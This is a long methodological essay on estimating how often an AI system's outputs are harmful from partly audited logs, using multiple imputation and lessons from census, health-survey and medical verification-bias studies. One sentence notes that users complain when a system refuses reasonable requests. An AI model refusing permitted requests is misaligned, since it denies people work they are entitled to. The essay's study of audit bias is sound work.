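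Accuracy on individual answers may be a poor guide for a company choosing a judge. In the study, the method that filled in individual answers most accurately, by one common measure, produced intervals that contained the right value only 73% to 85% of the time. The language models' performance also depended on the subject. With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b's coverage fell as low as 76% on one survey, while standard imputation's coverage never fell below 86%. A judge might therefore work well for one category of harm and badly for another.

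A sensible way to use a judge is to treat its score as one of the recorded variables and convert it into a probability of harm with a small model fitted to the audited sample. The company then runs the judge once and refits only the small model for each imputation.

### PEMI, a test on missing labels

Dervovic and Cashmore's Performance Estimation by Multiple Imputation (PEMI) is the closest test of these ideas on the labels used to evaluate AI. It estimates how well a classifier performs when some of the test labels are missing. A calibrated model gives each unlabelled item a probability of being positive. Calibrated means that, for example, about 20% of the items given a 20% probability are positive. PEMI uses these probabilities to draw a label at random for each unlabelled item, computes the performance measure, and repeats the process. The results form a distribution of plausible values.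 A variant, PEMI-Gauss, uses a normal curve instead of simulation.

Dervovic and Cashmore tried PEMI on six public datasets, covering subjects such as bank marketing, diabetes and credit risk, and hid up to 30% of the test labels. With 30% hidden completely at random, PEMI's average error in estimating recall (the share of true positives that the classifier catches) was about 0.010, compared with 0.015 when they ignored the unlabelled items. The error depended heavily on calibration. It rose to 0.060 when they set every unlabelled item's probability to the share of positives in the training data, and to 0.103 when they set it to one half.

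They also hid labels in a way that was missing not at random (MNAR), setting the share of positives among the hidden labels at values from 10% to 90%. All the methods did worse. PEMI-Gauss still generally did better than ignoring the unlabelled items, except on recall. When few of the hidden labels were positive, the calibrated probabilities were too high, and for precision (the share of the classifier's positives that are right) cruder probabilities gave a better-shaped distribution. An audit would have the same problem if reviewers had picked out harmful outputs to label.

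PEMI keeps its probabilities fixed, so it skips step 2. Dervovic and Cashmore prove a theorem that might seem to justify this. If each item's calibrated probability is drawn from a Beta distribution whose mean is the true probability and whose variance is below a certain limit, PEMI-Gauss is as accurate as it would be with exact probabilities. The proof uses the fact that drawing a probability at random and then drawing a label with that probability gives the label the same distribution as drawing it with the average probability.

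However, the theorem covers noise that is independent across items and averages zero. In the running example, all 979,000 unlabelled outputs that the judge passed share a single estimated rate, which comes from one harmful label, so any error in that rate affects all of them in the same direction. Independent errors of the same size would easily meet the theorem's limit and would give the number of harmful outputs in this group a standard deviation of about 31, but the shared error raises it to about 979.

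PEMI's good results are therefore weak evidence about intervals for a harm audit. At most 30% of the test labels were missing, and the calibrator learned from separate training data with complete labels. In an audit, 99.8% of the labels can be missing, and the calibrator must learn from the few that exist. A simple remedy is for the analyst to refit the calibrator to a new bootstrap sample of the audited outputs before each round of draws.

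### Several kinds of harm, and blank items

When an audit has several labels for each output and some are blank, analysts usually impute them by chained equations. They first fill every gap with a rough guess. Then they take the variables in turn, regressing each one on all the others and replacing its guesses with draws from that regression. After several cycles, the current values make one completed dataset.

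In *Multiple Imputation with Massive Data*, Si, Heeringa and colleagues (2020) used chained equations to impute the wealth of 9,063 American families from a survey with 409 variables, partly to answer critics who thought the method impractical for such data. Regressions often failed because some variables nearly duplicated others, so the team removed the near-duplicates and limited each regression to at most ten selected predictors. For many kinds of wealth, they used one model for whether a family had any and another for how much. A harm audit could treat severity the same way, imputing first whether an output is harmful and then how bad it is.

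Chained equations may converge poorly when almost all values are missing. When Härkänen and colleagues used them on the combined Finnish survey and register data, most of the imputed variables converged slowly or not at all. A company could probably avoid this by using chained equations only on the few thousand audited outputs, to fill in the blank items. For the rest of the log, it would then draw one label at a time, first hate from the recorded variables, then harassment from the recorded variables and hate, and so on. This second step needs no cycling because each regression uses only variables that already have values.

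### When the model is wrong

A common mistake in an imputation model is to leave out an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose 80% of a log of one million outputs is in English, and the judge flags 2% of the outputs in every language. The judge works well in English, but its flags are only weakly related to harm in other languages. Auditors label 500 random outputs from each of four groups (flagged and unflagged, in English and in other languages), and the harm rates they find exactly match the true rates. The last column shows the estimates from a logistic regression on flag and language with no interaction between them.

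| Group | Outputs | Harmful, true rate | Harmful, model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, flagged | 16,000 | 40% | 38.2% |
| English, unflagged | 784,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Other, flagged | 4,000 | 4% | 5.8% |
| Other, unflagged | 196,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

The model assumes that a flag multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor in every language. This assumption raises the estimated harm rate for unflagged English outputs tenfold. The imputed harm rate for the whole log is 2.24%, while the true rate is 1.20%. Redrawing the parameters wouldn't fix this, since every draw comes from the same wrong model. But the analyst can catch the mistake by comparing the model's predictions with the audit labels. The model predicts about ten harmful outputs among the 500 unflagged English ones, and the auditors found one.

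The form of the imputation model can cause similar problems. *Multiple imputation for handling missing outcome data when estimating the relative risk* reports simulations in which the imputation model treated a yes-or-no outcome as normally distributed. In one case, the estimated relative risk was 2.19 when the true value was 3, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time.

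Adding interactions can cause a different problem, because it divides the audited sample into smaller groups, some of which may contain no harmful labels. Statisticians call this separation or perfect prediction. White and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, in which one group has 100 observed failures, no successes and 100 missing values. The best-fitting coefficient is infinite, so the software returns a huge estimate with an even larger standard error. A draw from such a wide normal distribution is usually a very large positive or very large negative coefficient, so the software tends to impute all 100 missing values as failures or all 100 as successes. In a version with three possible outcomes, the software imputed an outcome never observed in that group for an average of 42% of the group's missing values.

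This could happen in the running example, where more than a third of such audits would find no harmful outputs among the 1,000 unflagged outputs they label. Software with this fault would then mark all 979,000 unlabelled outputs in the group as harmful in about half the completed logs, and the estimated harm rate would be near 50%. Anyone would notice that, but they might miss the same fault in a small group. If auditors labelled 20 of 2,000 outputs in a rare language and found no harm, the fault would add about 0.1 percentage points to the estimated harm rate of the whole log.

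Some programs stop with an error message instead, which is inconvenient but much safer. Stata does this in an example in *Practical strategies for handling breakdown of multiple imputation procedures*.

White and colleagues compare several fixes: a Beta prior for each group, the bootstrap, a penalised regression that keeps the coefficients finite, and adding a few artificial records with small weights. All worked well in their simple example. In the group with no observed successes, the bootstrap imputed none and the other methods imputed a few.

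That difference is trivial with 100 missing values but not with 979,000. If the audit found no harm among the 1,000 unflagged outputs, the bootstrap would impute none in the rest of the group, and the estimated harm rate for the log would be 0.600%. A Beta(1, 1) prior would impute about 977 harmful outputs and give 0.698%. A Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which White and colleagues also tried, would give 0.649%. The company can't tell from the labels which estimate is right, so it should choose its prior before the audit and report it. The bootstrap seems the worst choice here, because after 1,000 harmless labels it would impute the other 979,000 outputs as harmless with no uncertainty.

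### When the analysis doesn't match the imputation

Imputed labels can also mislead people who use them for an analysis the imputation model didn't allow for. In 1994 Xiao-Li Meng introduced a condition called congeniality, which roughly requires that the imputation model and the later analysis could both come from a single model of the data. Yang and Kim explain that without congeniality, Rubin's formula can overestimate or underestimate the variance. They consider the condition quite restrictive when people will use the same imputed data for many purposes, and prefer fractional imputation, a related method that doesn't need it.

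This is probably a minor concern for the harm rate of a whole log, because the analysis of each completed log is only a count. It becomes serious when someone compares groups. Suppose the imputation model uses only the judge's flag, and a colleague later uses the completed logs to compare two languages. Each language has half of the flagged outputs, and 40% of those outputs are harmful in one language and 20% in the other, so the model imputes harm at a rate of 30% in both. Since 95% of the flagged outputs have imputed labels, the difference between the languages shrinks from 20 points to about one.

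Si and colleagues repeat the usual advice to include in the imputation model every variable that a later analysis might use. But with only a few thousand labels, including many variables leaves some groups with no harmful examples. A company that stores completed logs for reuse should therefore store a list of the model's variables alongside them, and go back to the human labels for any comparison that uses a variable not on the list.

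## What happened when health surveys were imputed into registers and censuses

The most direct way to test imputation is to hide known answers, impute them, and compare. Nobody can do this with harm labels for a whole AI log, because nobody has labelled one. But the 2011 census in England asked people about their general health, and a large household survey asked a much smaller group almost the same question. Popham, Whitley and colleagues (2021) used both sources to test the method in *Standard multiple imputation of survey data didn’t perform better than simple substitution*.

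### Self-rated health in the English census

Popham and colleagues deleted the answers to the health question from 1,390,094 census records of people aged 25 to 64, then imputed them from the answers of 134,083 survey respondents. The imputation models used eight variables that both sources recorded: age, sex, housing tenure, region, education, marital status, country of birth and ethnicity. They also included every interaction among the first four. The team tried four kinds of regression, made 90 imputations, and combined the results with Rubin's rules.

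| Source of the figure | Bad or very bad health | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Census answers | 5.1% | |
| Survey answers, no imputation | 6.2% | |
| Imputed, logistic regression | 6.3% | 6.1% to 6.4% |
| Imputed, Poisson regression | 6.2% | 6.0% to 6.3% |
| Imputed, ordinal logistic regression | 6.2% | 6.0% to 6.3% |
| Imputed, multinomial logistic regression | 6.5% | 6.3% to 6.7% |

None of the four imputed figures was closer to the census than the survey's own figure, and two were further away. The census completed with logistic regression overcounted people in bad health by about 16,000. The interval for that estimate was 0.3 percentage points wide, and its lower end was a full percentage point above the true figure.

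The interval was so narrow because it allowed for chance and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that survey and census respondents who matched on the eight variables had answered differently. A larger survey would have narrowed the interval further around the same wrong figure.

Imputation reproduced the differences between groups much better than the overall level of bad health. Popham and colleagues divided the population into 576 groups by age, sex, tenure and region, and compared the imputed share in bad health with the true share in each. The correlation was 0.95 with logistic regression, only slightly higher than the raw survey's 0.93. The true share was typically about 0.82 times the imputed one, in both healthy and unhealthy groups. An AI company whose estimates had this fault could still tell which kinds of output were more often harmful, but it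 would overstate the harm rate by about a fifth.

Ordinal regression overestimated bad health both in the groups with the least of it and in the groups with the most, and its overall figure was still 6.2%. It had at first looked like the best of the four models because the line relating its imputed shares to the true ones had a slope of 1.00. A company that judged its imputation model by a single measure of fit could miss similar errors.

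### Why the imputed figure was too high

Popham and colleagues mainly suspect the imputation model. They think it couldn't fully account for the differences between the two populations, perhaps because it lacked important variables or because their software couldn't handle more interactions. They also mention that 90% of the combined records lacked an answer. That seems unlikely to be the main problem, because a high share of missing values makes an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it if the answers are missing at random (MAR) and the model is right.

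The differences that the model could correct for partly cancelled out, so the correction barely changed the figure. Survey respondents were slightly older than people in the census, which would make their health worse, but they were also better educated and more likely to own their homes, which would make it better.

This survey made the population look too sick, whereas health surveys usually make it look too healthy because they miss sick people. One possible cause is that people in bad health were more likely to take part than others with the same recorded characteristics, perhaps because interviewers found them at home more often. If they were about a quarter more likely to take part, that would explain the whole error.

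Another possible cause is the way people were asked. The census question was "How is your health in general?", and the survey version added "would you say it was …" before the same five answers. Taylor, Twigg and Moon compared the same survey with the census in *The convergent validity of three surveys as alternative sources of health information*. They pointed out a larger difference, which was that the householder was responsible for getting the paper census form filled in, while interviewers put the survey questions to individuals. They too found a mismatch, although they counted "fair" health as poor and Popham and colleagues didn't. In seven of the nine English regions, the census figure was outside the survey's 95% interval.

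After the 2021 census, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) telephoned 11,939 people who had taken part and asked them the census questions again, telling them to think back to census day. Only 66.6% gave the same answer about their general health, though agreement rose to 86.1% when the ONS grouped the five answers into three. About as many people reported better health on the telephone as reported worse, so being asked by an interviewer doesn't seem to have shifted the answers much in either direction.

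That counts against the second explanation, though not strongly. A net shift of one person in a hundred into "bad" health would be enough to cause the error in the imputed census, and it could easily go unnoticed among so many changed answers. Only 7.9% of the households the ONS approached took part. Disability answers shifted the other way, with 57% of the people who changed their answer telling the interviewer that their condition affected them less than they had put on the form. If people had described their general health in the same way, the survey would have looked healthier than the census. Nobody has established which cause was responsible.

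Rendall, Ghosh-Dastidar and colleagues (2011) argue in *Multiple Imputation For Combined-Survey Estimation With Incomplete Regressors* that MAR is more plausible when a survey never asked a question, as in this experiment, than when people were asked and didn't answer. However, their method first assumes that the two surveys sample the same population and use equivalent questions. The English data must have broken at least one of these conditions, unless the model was badly wrong.

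A company auditing its own log can rule out the first problem by drawing a random sample of outputs and labelling every one in it. The second problem, which is easier to overlook, would arise if the auditors applied a different standard from the company's definition of harm. For example, the definition might depend on the whole conversation while the auditors see only the last reply, or some labels might date from before a change in the guidelines. Imputation would then extend the auditors' standard to the whole log, and the interval would not account for the resulting error.

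Popham and colleagues recommend that others check their imputations the same way, by imputing a variable the large dataset already contains. A company could do this with users' thumbs-down ratings, for example. The analyst would hide the ratings outside the audited sample, impute them, and compare the resulting total with the real one. A large mismatch would suggest that the audited outputs were unrepresentative or the imputation model was poor. A good match would be reassuring about the imputed ratings, but harmful outputs could still be over-represented in the audit for reasons unrelated to ratings.

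### Clinical examinations in Catalonia

The English survey and census were separate exercises, whereas an audited sample normally comes from the log itself. *Improving prevalence estimation through data fusion* (Aluja-Banet, Daunis-i-Estadella and colleagues, 2015) used data more like an audited log. The large dataset was a 2006 health survey of 11,614 adults in Catalonia. A random subsample of 1,508 of them also had a medical examination that measured blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and weight.

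The team imputed the examination results for the other 10,106 people from self-reported data, including height, weight, smoking and any treatment for diabetes or high blood pressure. The team did this 20 times, then predicted who had cardiovascular disease and diabetes.

| Condition | Examined people only | Examined and imputed | Standard deviation fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 10.5% | 10.3% | 1.67 |
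| Diabetes | 6.4% | 6.6% | 1.42 |

Imputation barely changed the estimates and made them more precise. To get the same precision without it, the team would have had to examine about 2.8 times as many people for cardiovascular disease and twice as many for diabetes. The examined group was a random subsample, so its estimates should have been about right on average, and the small change is a good sign. But unlike Popham and colleagues, who had a complete set of census answers, the team had no complete set of examinations to compare with.

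*Prevalence estimation by joint use of big data and health survey* reports that Schenker and colleagues had used the same approach in the United States, imputing clinical measurements from a smaller examination survey into a large survey of self-reported health. Aluja-Banet and colleagues describe Schenker's results as equivalent to their own.

They also warn that the gain in precision may not hold elsewhere, because it depends on how good the imputation model is. The model in Catalonia had unusually good information, because the clinical definition of high blood sugar included anyone taking diabetes medication and the large survey had included a question about that. The value to be imputed was therefore practically known for some people.

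An AI judge may help much less. Suppose the auditors in the running example had drawn their 2,000 outputs at random from the whole log. Imputing the remaining labels from the judge's flag would reduce the standard error from about 0.19 percentage points to 0.16, a factor of less than 1.2, because the flag explains only about a quarter of the variance in harm. The much larger gain in the original example came mostly from auditing a higher share of the flagged outputs, which the company can do without imputation.

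The Catalan results are less reassuring for smaller groups. Among the examined people, cardiovascular disease was more common in men (11.3%) than in women (9.8%), but after imputation the order reversed, with 9.8% in men and 10.7% in women. Changes of this size could be due to chance, since each sex had only several hundred examined people. Still, if a company compared harm rates between two languages or two products, imputation could also reverse their order, even when the harm rate of the whole log was stable.

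Aluja-Banet and colleagues also compared three ways of imputing by repeatedly imputing the results of people who had been examined. Regression came closest to each person's true values. A method based on a joint probability distribution for all the variables better preserved averages and correlations, and copying values from similar people gave the most realistic spread. A harm rate is an average, so a company shouldn't choose an imputation model only on its accuracy for individual outputs.

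### People who were selected but didn't answer

*Using administrative register data for adjusting non-response bias* (Kontto, Tolonen and Salonen, 2025) analyses a Finnish gambling survey that only 7,153 of the 19,741 people selected (36.2%) answered. Response rates ranged from 16.8% to 51.4% between groups. Registers supplied the age, income, education, employment and native language of everyone selected, so the team could impute the missing answers.

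Imputation barely changed the share of people who had gambled in the past year (81.9% among respondents, 82.3% after imputation), but it raised the share with a gambling problem from 1.9% to 2.8%. For the 2.8% figure to be right, about 3.3% of non-respondents must have had a problem, 1.7 times the rate among respondents. Kontto and colleagues explain that the groups least likely to respond, such as people with low incomes, also tend to have more gambling problems. Gambling in general isn't concentrated in those groups.

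Survey weights, a more common correction, gave 2.2%. They used fewer variables than the imputation, leaving out income and employment for example, which may be why they changed the estimate less. The true figure is unknown, so the study can't show that 2.8% is closer to it than 2.2%, but the gap between them shows how much the estimate for a rare outcome can depend on the correction.

The same could happen in an audit if labels were harder to get for kinds of output that were more often harmful. Suppose the company had few reviewers for some languages, and both the judge and the system worked badly in those languages. The available labels would then make the system look too safe. Imputation could correct this only if the imputation model included language and the unreviewed outputs in each language were like the reviewed ones.

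Mcminn and colleagues' work on alcohol shows why that condition is so hard to check. They tested a method for countries where researchers can't look up the people who refused a survey. The method compares the participants with the whole population by age, sex, education, alcohol-related hospital stays and deaths. When a group is underrepresented among the participants, the method creates artificial records to make up the difference, then imputes alcohol consumption for those records.

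Finland was a good place to test this because its registers do identify the people who refused. McMinn and colleagues made 70 sets of artificial non-participants and compared the results with those for the real non-participants. With the artificial records, men's average weekly consumption was 128.6 grams of pure alcohol, compared with 130.7 grams with the real ones, a difference of 1.6%. For women, the figures were 34.3 and 34.7 grams, a difference of 1.1%. The largest difference in any education group was 2.4%, for men with secondary education, which was within the 5% the team had decided was acceptable.

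These results don't show whether the drinking estimates were right, because the real non-participants hadn't answered the questions about alcohol either. The team had to impute their consumption too, with the same model and the same MAR assumption. The comparison tested only whether the artificial people resembled the real ones. Finding out what non-participants really drank would have required going back to ask them.

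Mcminn and colleagues then treated the answers as missing not at random (MNAR). They assumed that non-participants who had been hospitalised or had died because of alcohol drank more than participants with the same outcomes, and recalculated the averages for several sizes of this difference.

| Assumed drinking of non-participants with alcohol-related harm | Average, artificial non-participants (g per week) | Average, real non-participants (g per week) |
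|---|---|---|
| As the MAR model predicts | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| 2 times the average for participants with such harm | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| 10 times | 99.4 | 100.4 |
| 17 times | 114.4 | 115.9 |

From the first row to the last, both averages rise by more than 40%, but they never differ from each other by more than 1.3%. Close agreement between them is therefore no evidence for MAR. (In smaller groups they did separate. The gap reached 16.4% for women with only primary education.)

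These calculations changed the drinking of only about 6% of the non-participants, or roughly 64 of the 7,167 people invited. In the last row, each of them would drink around 4 kilograms of pure alcohol a week, which is unrealistic. Doubling their consumption is much more plausible, and it raises the overall average by less than 3%. The Finnish estimate is therefore fairly robust to moderate failures of MAR, partly because 85.5% of the people invited returned the questionnaire.

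A return rate of 99% can leave more doubt about the rate of a rare harm than a return rate of 85.5% left about average drinking. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 unflagged outputs selected in the running example came back without a label. Under MAR, the estimated harm rate would stay at about 0.70%. But the estimate should have been 0.80% if one of the ten was harmful, and 1.68% if all ten were.

### What extra records do for precision

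In the remaining Finnish study, Härkänen and colleagues used the register for a different purpose, to measure more precisely how risk factors such as smoking relate to heart disease. Of the 7,938 people in their survey sample, 4,792 had complete data, and 575 of those developed heart disease. Adding the large register sample raised the number of cases to 91,073, but nearly all values of the survey's risk factors were then missing.

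They first tried the idea on 240 simulated datasets of 100,000 people each, keeping three of the five risk factors for only 1% to 20% of the people, chosen at random. When the outcome was whether someone fell ill, imputation came closer to the true coefficients than an analysis of the complete records alone in 53% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the variable and the share observed. When the outcome was the time until someone fell ill, imputation was closer in fewer than half of the datasets in 57 of 60 comparisons, although the two approaches had similar average errors.

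In the real data, with time to disease as the outcome, the answer depended heavily on which records they used. Here are the results for gender, from models that also included the other risk factors:

| Records used | People | Gender coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete survey records | 4,792 | −1.069 | 0.135 |
| Whole survey sample, gaps imputed | 7,938 | −0.678 | 0.042 |
| Survey and register samples, gaps imputed | 492,421 | −0.069 | 0.010 |

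If these are logarithms of ratios between the sexes' rates of heart disease, one sex had 34% of the other's rate in the first analysis, 51% in the second and 93% in the third. The standard errors are far too small for chance to explain the differences. The register records everyone's gender, so only the people in the analysis and the imputed values of the other risk factors changed. The coefficient for height changed sign, from −0.039 in the complete records to 0.013 in the combined data.

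The true coefficients are unknown, so the third analysis isn't necessarily the best just because it has the smallest standard error. It is hard to trust because the averages of many imputed variables were still drifting when the imputation ended after 15 cycles. Härkänen and colleagues think the starting values were poor and suggest a much longer run. The complete records over-represent healthier people, since 12% of the people in them developed heart disease, compared with 16% of everyone selected for the survey.

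The standard errors in the combined analysis look suspicious as well. Rendall and colleagues explain what a second, larger dataset can add when it contains the outcome Y and one predictor, X₂, but lacks another predictor, X₁. In a linear regression, the variance of the coefficient for X₂ falls by the proportion

π(1 − a)[1 − b(1 − 2a)],

where π is the share of all records that come from the larger dataset, a is the squared correlation between Y and X₁ once X₂ is held fixed, and b is the squared correlation between X₁ and X₂. If π is 0.9 and both a and b are 0.1, the variance falls by about 75%. The coefficient for X₁ gains almost nothing unless X₁ and X₂ are very closely related, because the added records contain no direct information about how X₁ relates to Y.

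When Rendall and colleagues combined two American surveys to study disabling injuries at work, they found the expected large gains for variables present in both. Both Finnish datasets included gender, so a much smaller standard error for gender is plausible. But nobody had asked the added people whether they smoked, and the standard error for smoking still fell about as steeply, from 0.116 in the complete records to 0.008 in the combined data. The formula is for linear regression and the Finnish model was of another type, but it's hard to see where so much information about smoking could have come from. Using only 25 imputations can't explain a fall by a factor of 14, because it would make the standard errors vary by only about 14% from one run to the next.

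The added Finns could make some of the estimates more precise because the registers recorded which of them had developed heart disease. In a harm audit the outcome is missing, so unlabelled outputs help only to show how common each kind of output is. Imputation worked for yes-or-no outcomes in the simulations, but that success doesn't carry over to harm labels, because in the simulations the outcome was known for everyone and the risk factors were missing.

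Rendall and colleagues' check that two datasets are comparable has the same problem. They fit a model using only the variables in both datasets, then add a term for which dataset each record came from. If the extra term improves the fit, the datasets probably differ in a way the other variables don't capture. This works because both of their surveys recorded injuries. An AI company could run the check on users' ratings but not on harm, because it has no harm labels outside the audit.

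A company can check whether its reported precision is possible. Adding the unlabelled outputs in a log to a random labelled sample can cut the standard error of the harm rate to a tenth of what the sample alone gives, but only if the recorded variables and judge scores explain about 99% of the variance in harm. If an analyst reports such a gain with an ordinary judge, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the imputation, such as treating estimated harm rates as known.

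## When auditors choose what to label

Auditors who look for harm usually find a higher rate of it than a random sample would contain. If the recorded variables don't capture why they chose the outputs they labelled, the labels are missing not at random (MNAR), and imputation carries the inflated rate over to the rest of the log. The size of the error depends on how strongly the auditors favoured harmful outputs.

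### The selection ratio

Take a group of outputs that are alike on the recorded variables X. The group's selection ratio, λ, is how many times likelier a harmful output is to get a label than a harmless one:

λ = P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X, Y = 0).

If the labels are missing at random (MAR), λ is 1 in every group. To find out what happens otherwise, write Bayes' rule for the harmful outputs and again for the harmless ones, and divide one by the other. The overall chance of a label, P(R = 1 | X), cancels, which leaves

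odds of harm among audited outputs = λ × true odds of harm.

If the group's true harm rate is p, the auditors will therefore find an average rate of

λp / (1 − p + λp).

The imputation model learns this rate and applies it to the unaudited outputs. When harm is rare, the rate is close to λp, so a selection ratio of 2 roughly doubles the estimate. When harm is common, the same ratio raises the estimate by a smaller factor, for example from 30% to 46%.

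The table shows what this does to the running example, in which the true harm rate is 0.70%.

| Chance that auditors label a harmful output, relative to a harmless one | Rate found, flagged | Rate found, unflagged | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30% | 0.10% | 0.70% |
| Twice as high among flagged outputs only | 46% | 0.10% | 1.02% |
| Twice as high in both groups | 46% | 0.20% | 1.12% |
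| Half as high in both groups | 18% | 0.05% | 0.40% |
| Ten times as high in both groups | 81% | 0.99% | 2.59% |

Biased selection can cause much larger errors in the unflagged group. Only 14,000 of the flagged outputs are harmless, so biased selection there can add at most 1.4 percentage points to the estimate. The unflagged group has 979,020 harmless outputs. In the earlier example of emailed user reports that nobody linked to the log, the selection ratio among unflagged outputs was about 90, so the estimated number of harmful outputs in that group was 81,000 when the actual number was 980.

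More imputations or a larger log would not correct the estimate. With a selection ratio of 2 among the flagged outputs, the 95% interval would run from about 0.82% to 1.22% and miss the true rate. Using infinitely many imputations instead of 200 would reduce its width by about a quarter of one percent and leave it centred on 1.02%. A log of 100 million outputs with the same proportions would give the same estimate. A larger audit chosen in the same biased way would make the interval more misleading, because it would be narrower around the same wrong estimate. With 10,000 labels from each group, it would run from about 0.96% to 1.08%.

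If nobody audits the unflagged outputs, the labels will miss 980 of the 6,980 harmful outputs, or 14%. Even correct labels for all 20,000 flagged outputs would show only that the harm rate is at least 0.60%. If 1% of the unflagged outputs were harmful instead of 0.1%, the true rate would be 1.58%, but the company would have the same labels. Any figure for the unflagged outputs would have to be extrapolated, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that such extrapolation may be wrong.

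### Choices that make the system look more harmful

An experienced auditor may open a transcript because something about it seems off, and never record what it was. The selection ratio would stay at 1 if these hunches were unrelated to harm. But a good auditor's hunches do predict harm, and the better they predict it, the more the estimate will overstate the harm rate.

Auditors who label the outputs that users complained about will usually label too many harmful ones, because users are more likely to complain about a harmful output than a harmless one. But users also complain when a system refuses a reasonable request, and an audit based on those complaints could contain too many harmless outputs.

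Auditors may focus on a topic because it is in the news. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a medicine, and the auditors spend the month reading conversations about medicines. If those conversations are harmful more often than others with the same judge score, the estimated harm rate will be too high. This bias is easier to correct than the bias from auditors following a hunch, because the company can search the log afterwards and record which outputs mention medicines. The auditors still need to label some outputs on other topics.

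Stopping once the audit has found enough harm also raises the estimate, but for another reason. Suppose the auditors draw unflagged outputs at random and stop at the first harmful one. Whether they label a particular output doesn't depend on whether that output is harmful, so the selection ratio is 1. However, the audit always ends on a harmful output, and an early find gives a very high rate. With a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate would be about 0.69%, nearly seven times too high. Stopping at the second harmful output would roughly double the rate, and stopping at the tenth would raise it by about 11%. (If the auditors stop at the second or later, subtracting one from both the number of harmful outputs and the number of labels removes the bias.)

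Stopping partway through a conversation can have the opposite effect. A reviewer who stops reading at the first harmful reply leaves the later replies without labels, and those are probably harmful more often than average.

### Choices that make the system look safer

Reviewers may skip conversations that are long, in a foreign language or distressing. Length and language are easy to record, so the imputation model can allow for them, provided reviewers labelled some conversations of each kind. How distressing a conversation is is harder to record and more closely tied to harm. If reviewers skip the most distressing conversations among those with the same judge score, the estimate will be too low.

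Skipping long conversations matters if behaviour in them differs from behaviour in short ones. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, used a detector for insults, threats and similar hostility from users towards chatbots. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, it flagged 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. These figures describe users' behaviour, but harmful outputs could also become more common later in a conversation, and an audit of short conversations would mostly miss them.

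Conversations can also become unavailable after auditors have selected them. Medical researchers often face a similar problem. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a prostate cancer study in which 145 of 1,000 men qualified for an ultrasound and biopsy, but 54 of them didn't have the tests, for unknown reasons. In an audit, users might delete conversations that upset or embarrassed them, or lawyers might stop reviewers from seeing a conversation after a serious complaint. Either would make the estimated harm rate too low.

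Retention rules may have the opposite effect, leaving too many flagged conversations in a late audit of the remaining text. Under the Anthropic policy described earlier, the company can keep the text of a flagged conversation long after it would have removed an unflagged one. This excess does not bias the estimated harm rate if the imputation model includes the flag.

Reviewers who leave hard cases blank can bias the estimate in either direction. In most logs nearly all the easy cases are harmless, so the hard ones are probably harmful more often, and leaving them blank lowers the estimate. Among outputs that a judge scores as almost certainly harmful, the hard cases may be harmful less often than the easy ones, and in that case leaving them blank raises the estimate.

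A sample can contain many hard cases. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors labelled 240 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. After settling their disagreements, they had 74 safe responses, 58 harmful ones and 108 that were ambiguous or only partly harmful. Dropping the last group gives a harmful share of 44%, counting it as harmless gives 24%, and counting it as harmful gives 69%.

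When several of these things happen in one audit, their selection ratios multiply. If auditors are twice as likely to pick a harmful output, but reviewers are half as likely to return a label for one, the two biases cancel and the estimate is right by accident. If the company then persuaded its reviewers to label everything, the estimate would get worse. A believable harm rate is therefore weak evidence that the outputs were well chosen.

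### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate a screening test. The definitive test may be expensive or invasive, so they give it mainly to people whose screening results look suspicious. Researchers who analyse only the people who had the definitive test misjudge the screening test's accuracy, an error known as verification bias.

*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. A screening test catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Suppose doctors give the definitive test to all 170 people who screened positive but only 83 of the 830 who screened negative. They will find 82 cases, including the 80 that the screening test caught. The screening test's sensitivity, which is the share of cases it catches, will seem to be 98% when it is 80%. The disease will seem to affect 32% of people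 instead of 10%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes MAR given the screening result, and applies the disease rate among verified people with each result to everyone with that result, as the running example does with the judge's flag:

cases = 170 × (80 / 170) + 830 × (2 / 83) = 80 + 20 = 100.

Dividing the 80 by the 100 gives the test's sensitivity.

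The correction can change an estimate drastically, and sometimes by too much. Alonzo describes a study of 487 patients with chest pain who had an ultrasound scan of the heart under stress. Only 78 went on to have angiography, the definitive X-ray of the heart's arteries. The scan's sensitivity was 74.1% among those 78 patients and 24.0% after the correction. But 15 of the 28 patients who had angiography despite a negative scan turned out to have heart disease, which is a lot for people with a negative result, so the correction may have gone too far.

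Doctors may have sent those patients for angiography because they seemed ill in other ways. De Groot and colleagues describe a similar study in which the decision depended on patients' histories as well as their test results. If sick patients with negative scans were five times as likely to have angiography as healthy ones, the scan's sensitivity would be 47% instead of 24%. The estimated share of all patients who have heart disease would fall from 59% to 30%.

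In 1993 Xiao-Hua Zhou extended the correction to selection ratios other than 1. The analyst must supply the ratio for each screening result, and Alonzo notes that these ratios are usually unknown and may be hard to estimate. When the ratio is the same for both results and the disease is rare, Zhou's estimate of sensitivity is roughly the same as Begg and Greenes's. The estimates of the overall rate can still differ, although Alonzo says that Zhou's estimates reduce to Begg and Greenes's whenever the two ratios are equal. If the selection ratio were 2 in both groups of the running example, the Begg and Greenes correction would estimate the judge's sensitivity at 82.5%, close to the true 86.0%, but its estimate of the harm rate would be 60% too high.

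The harm rates among flagged and unflagged outputs correspond to what doctors call predictive values. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) write in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* that it is acceptable to report predictive values without adjustment. De Groot and colleagues are more careful, explaining that the values are unbiased if the screening result alone decided who got the definitive test, but not if other information about the patient also played a part. An audit guided by hunches or complaints would break that condition.

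### What a single biopsy had to stand for

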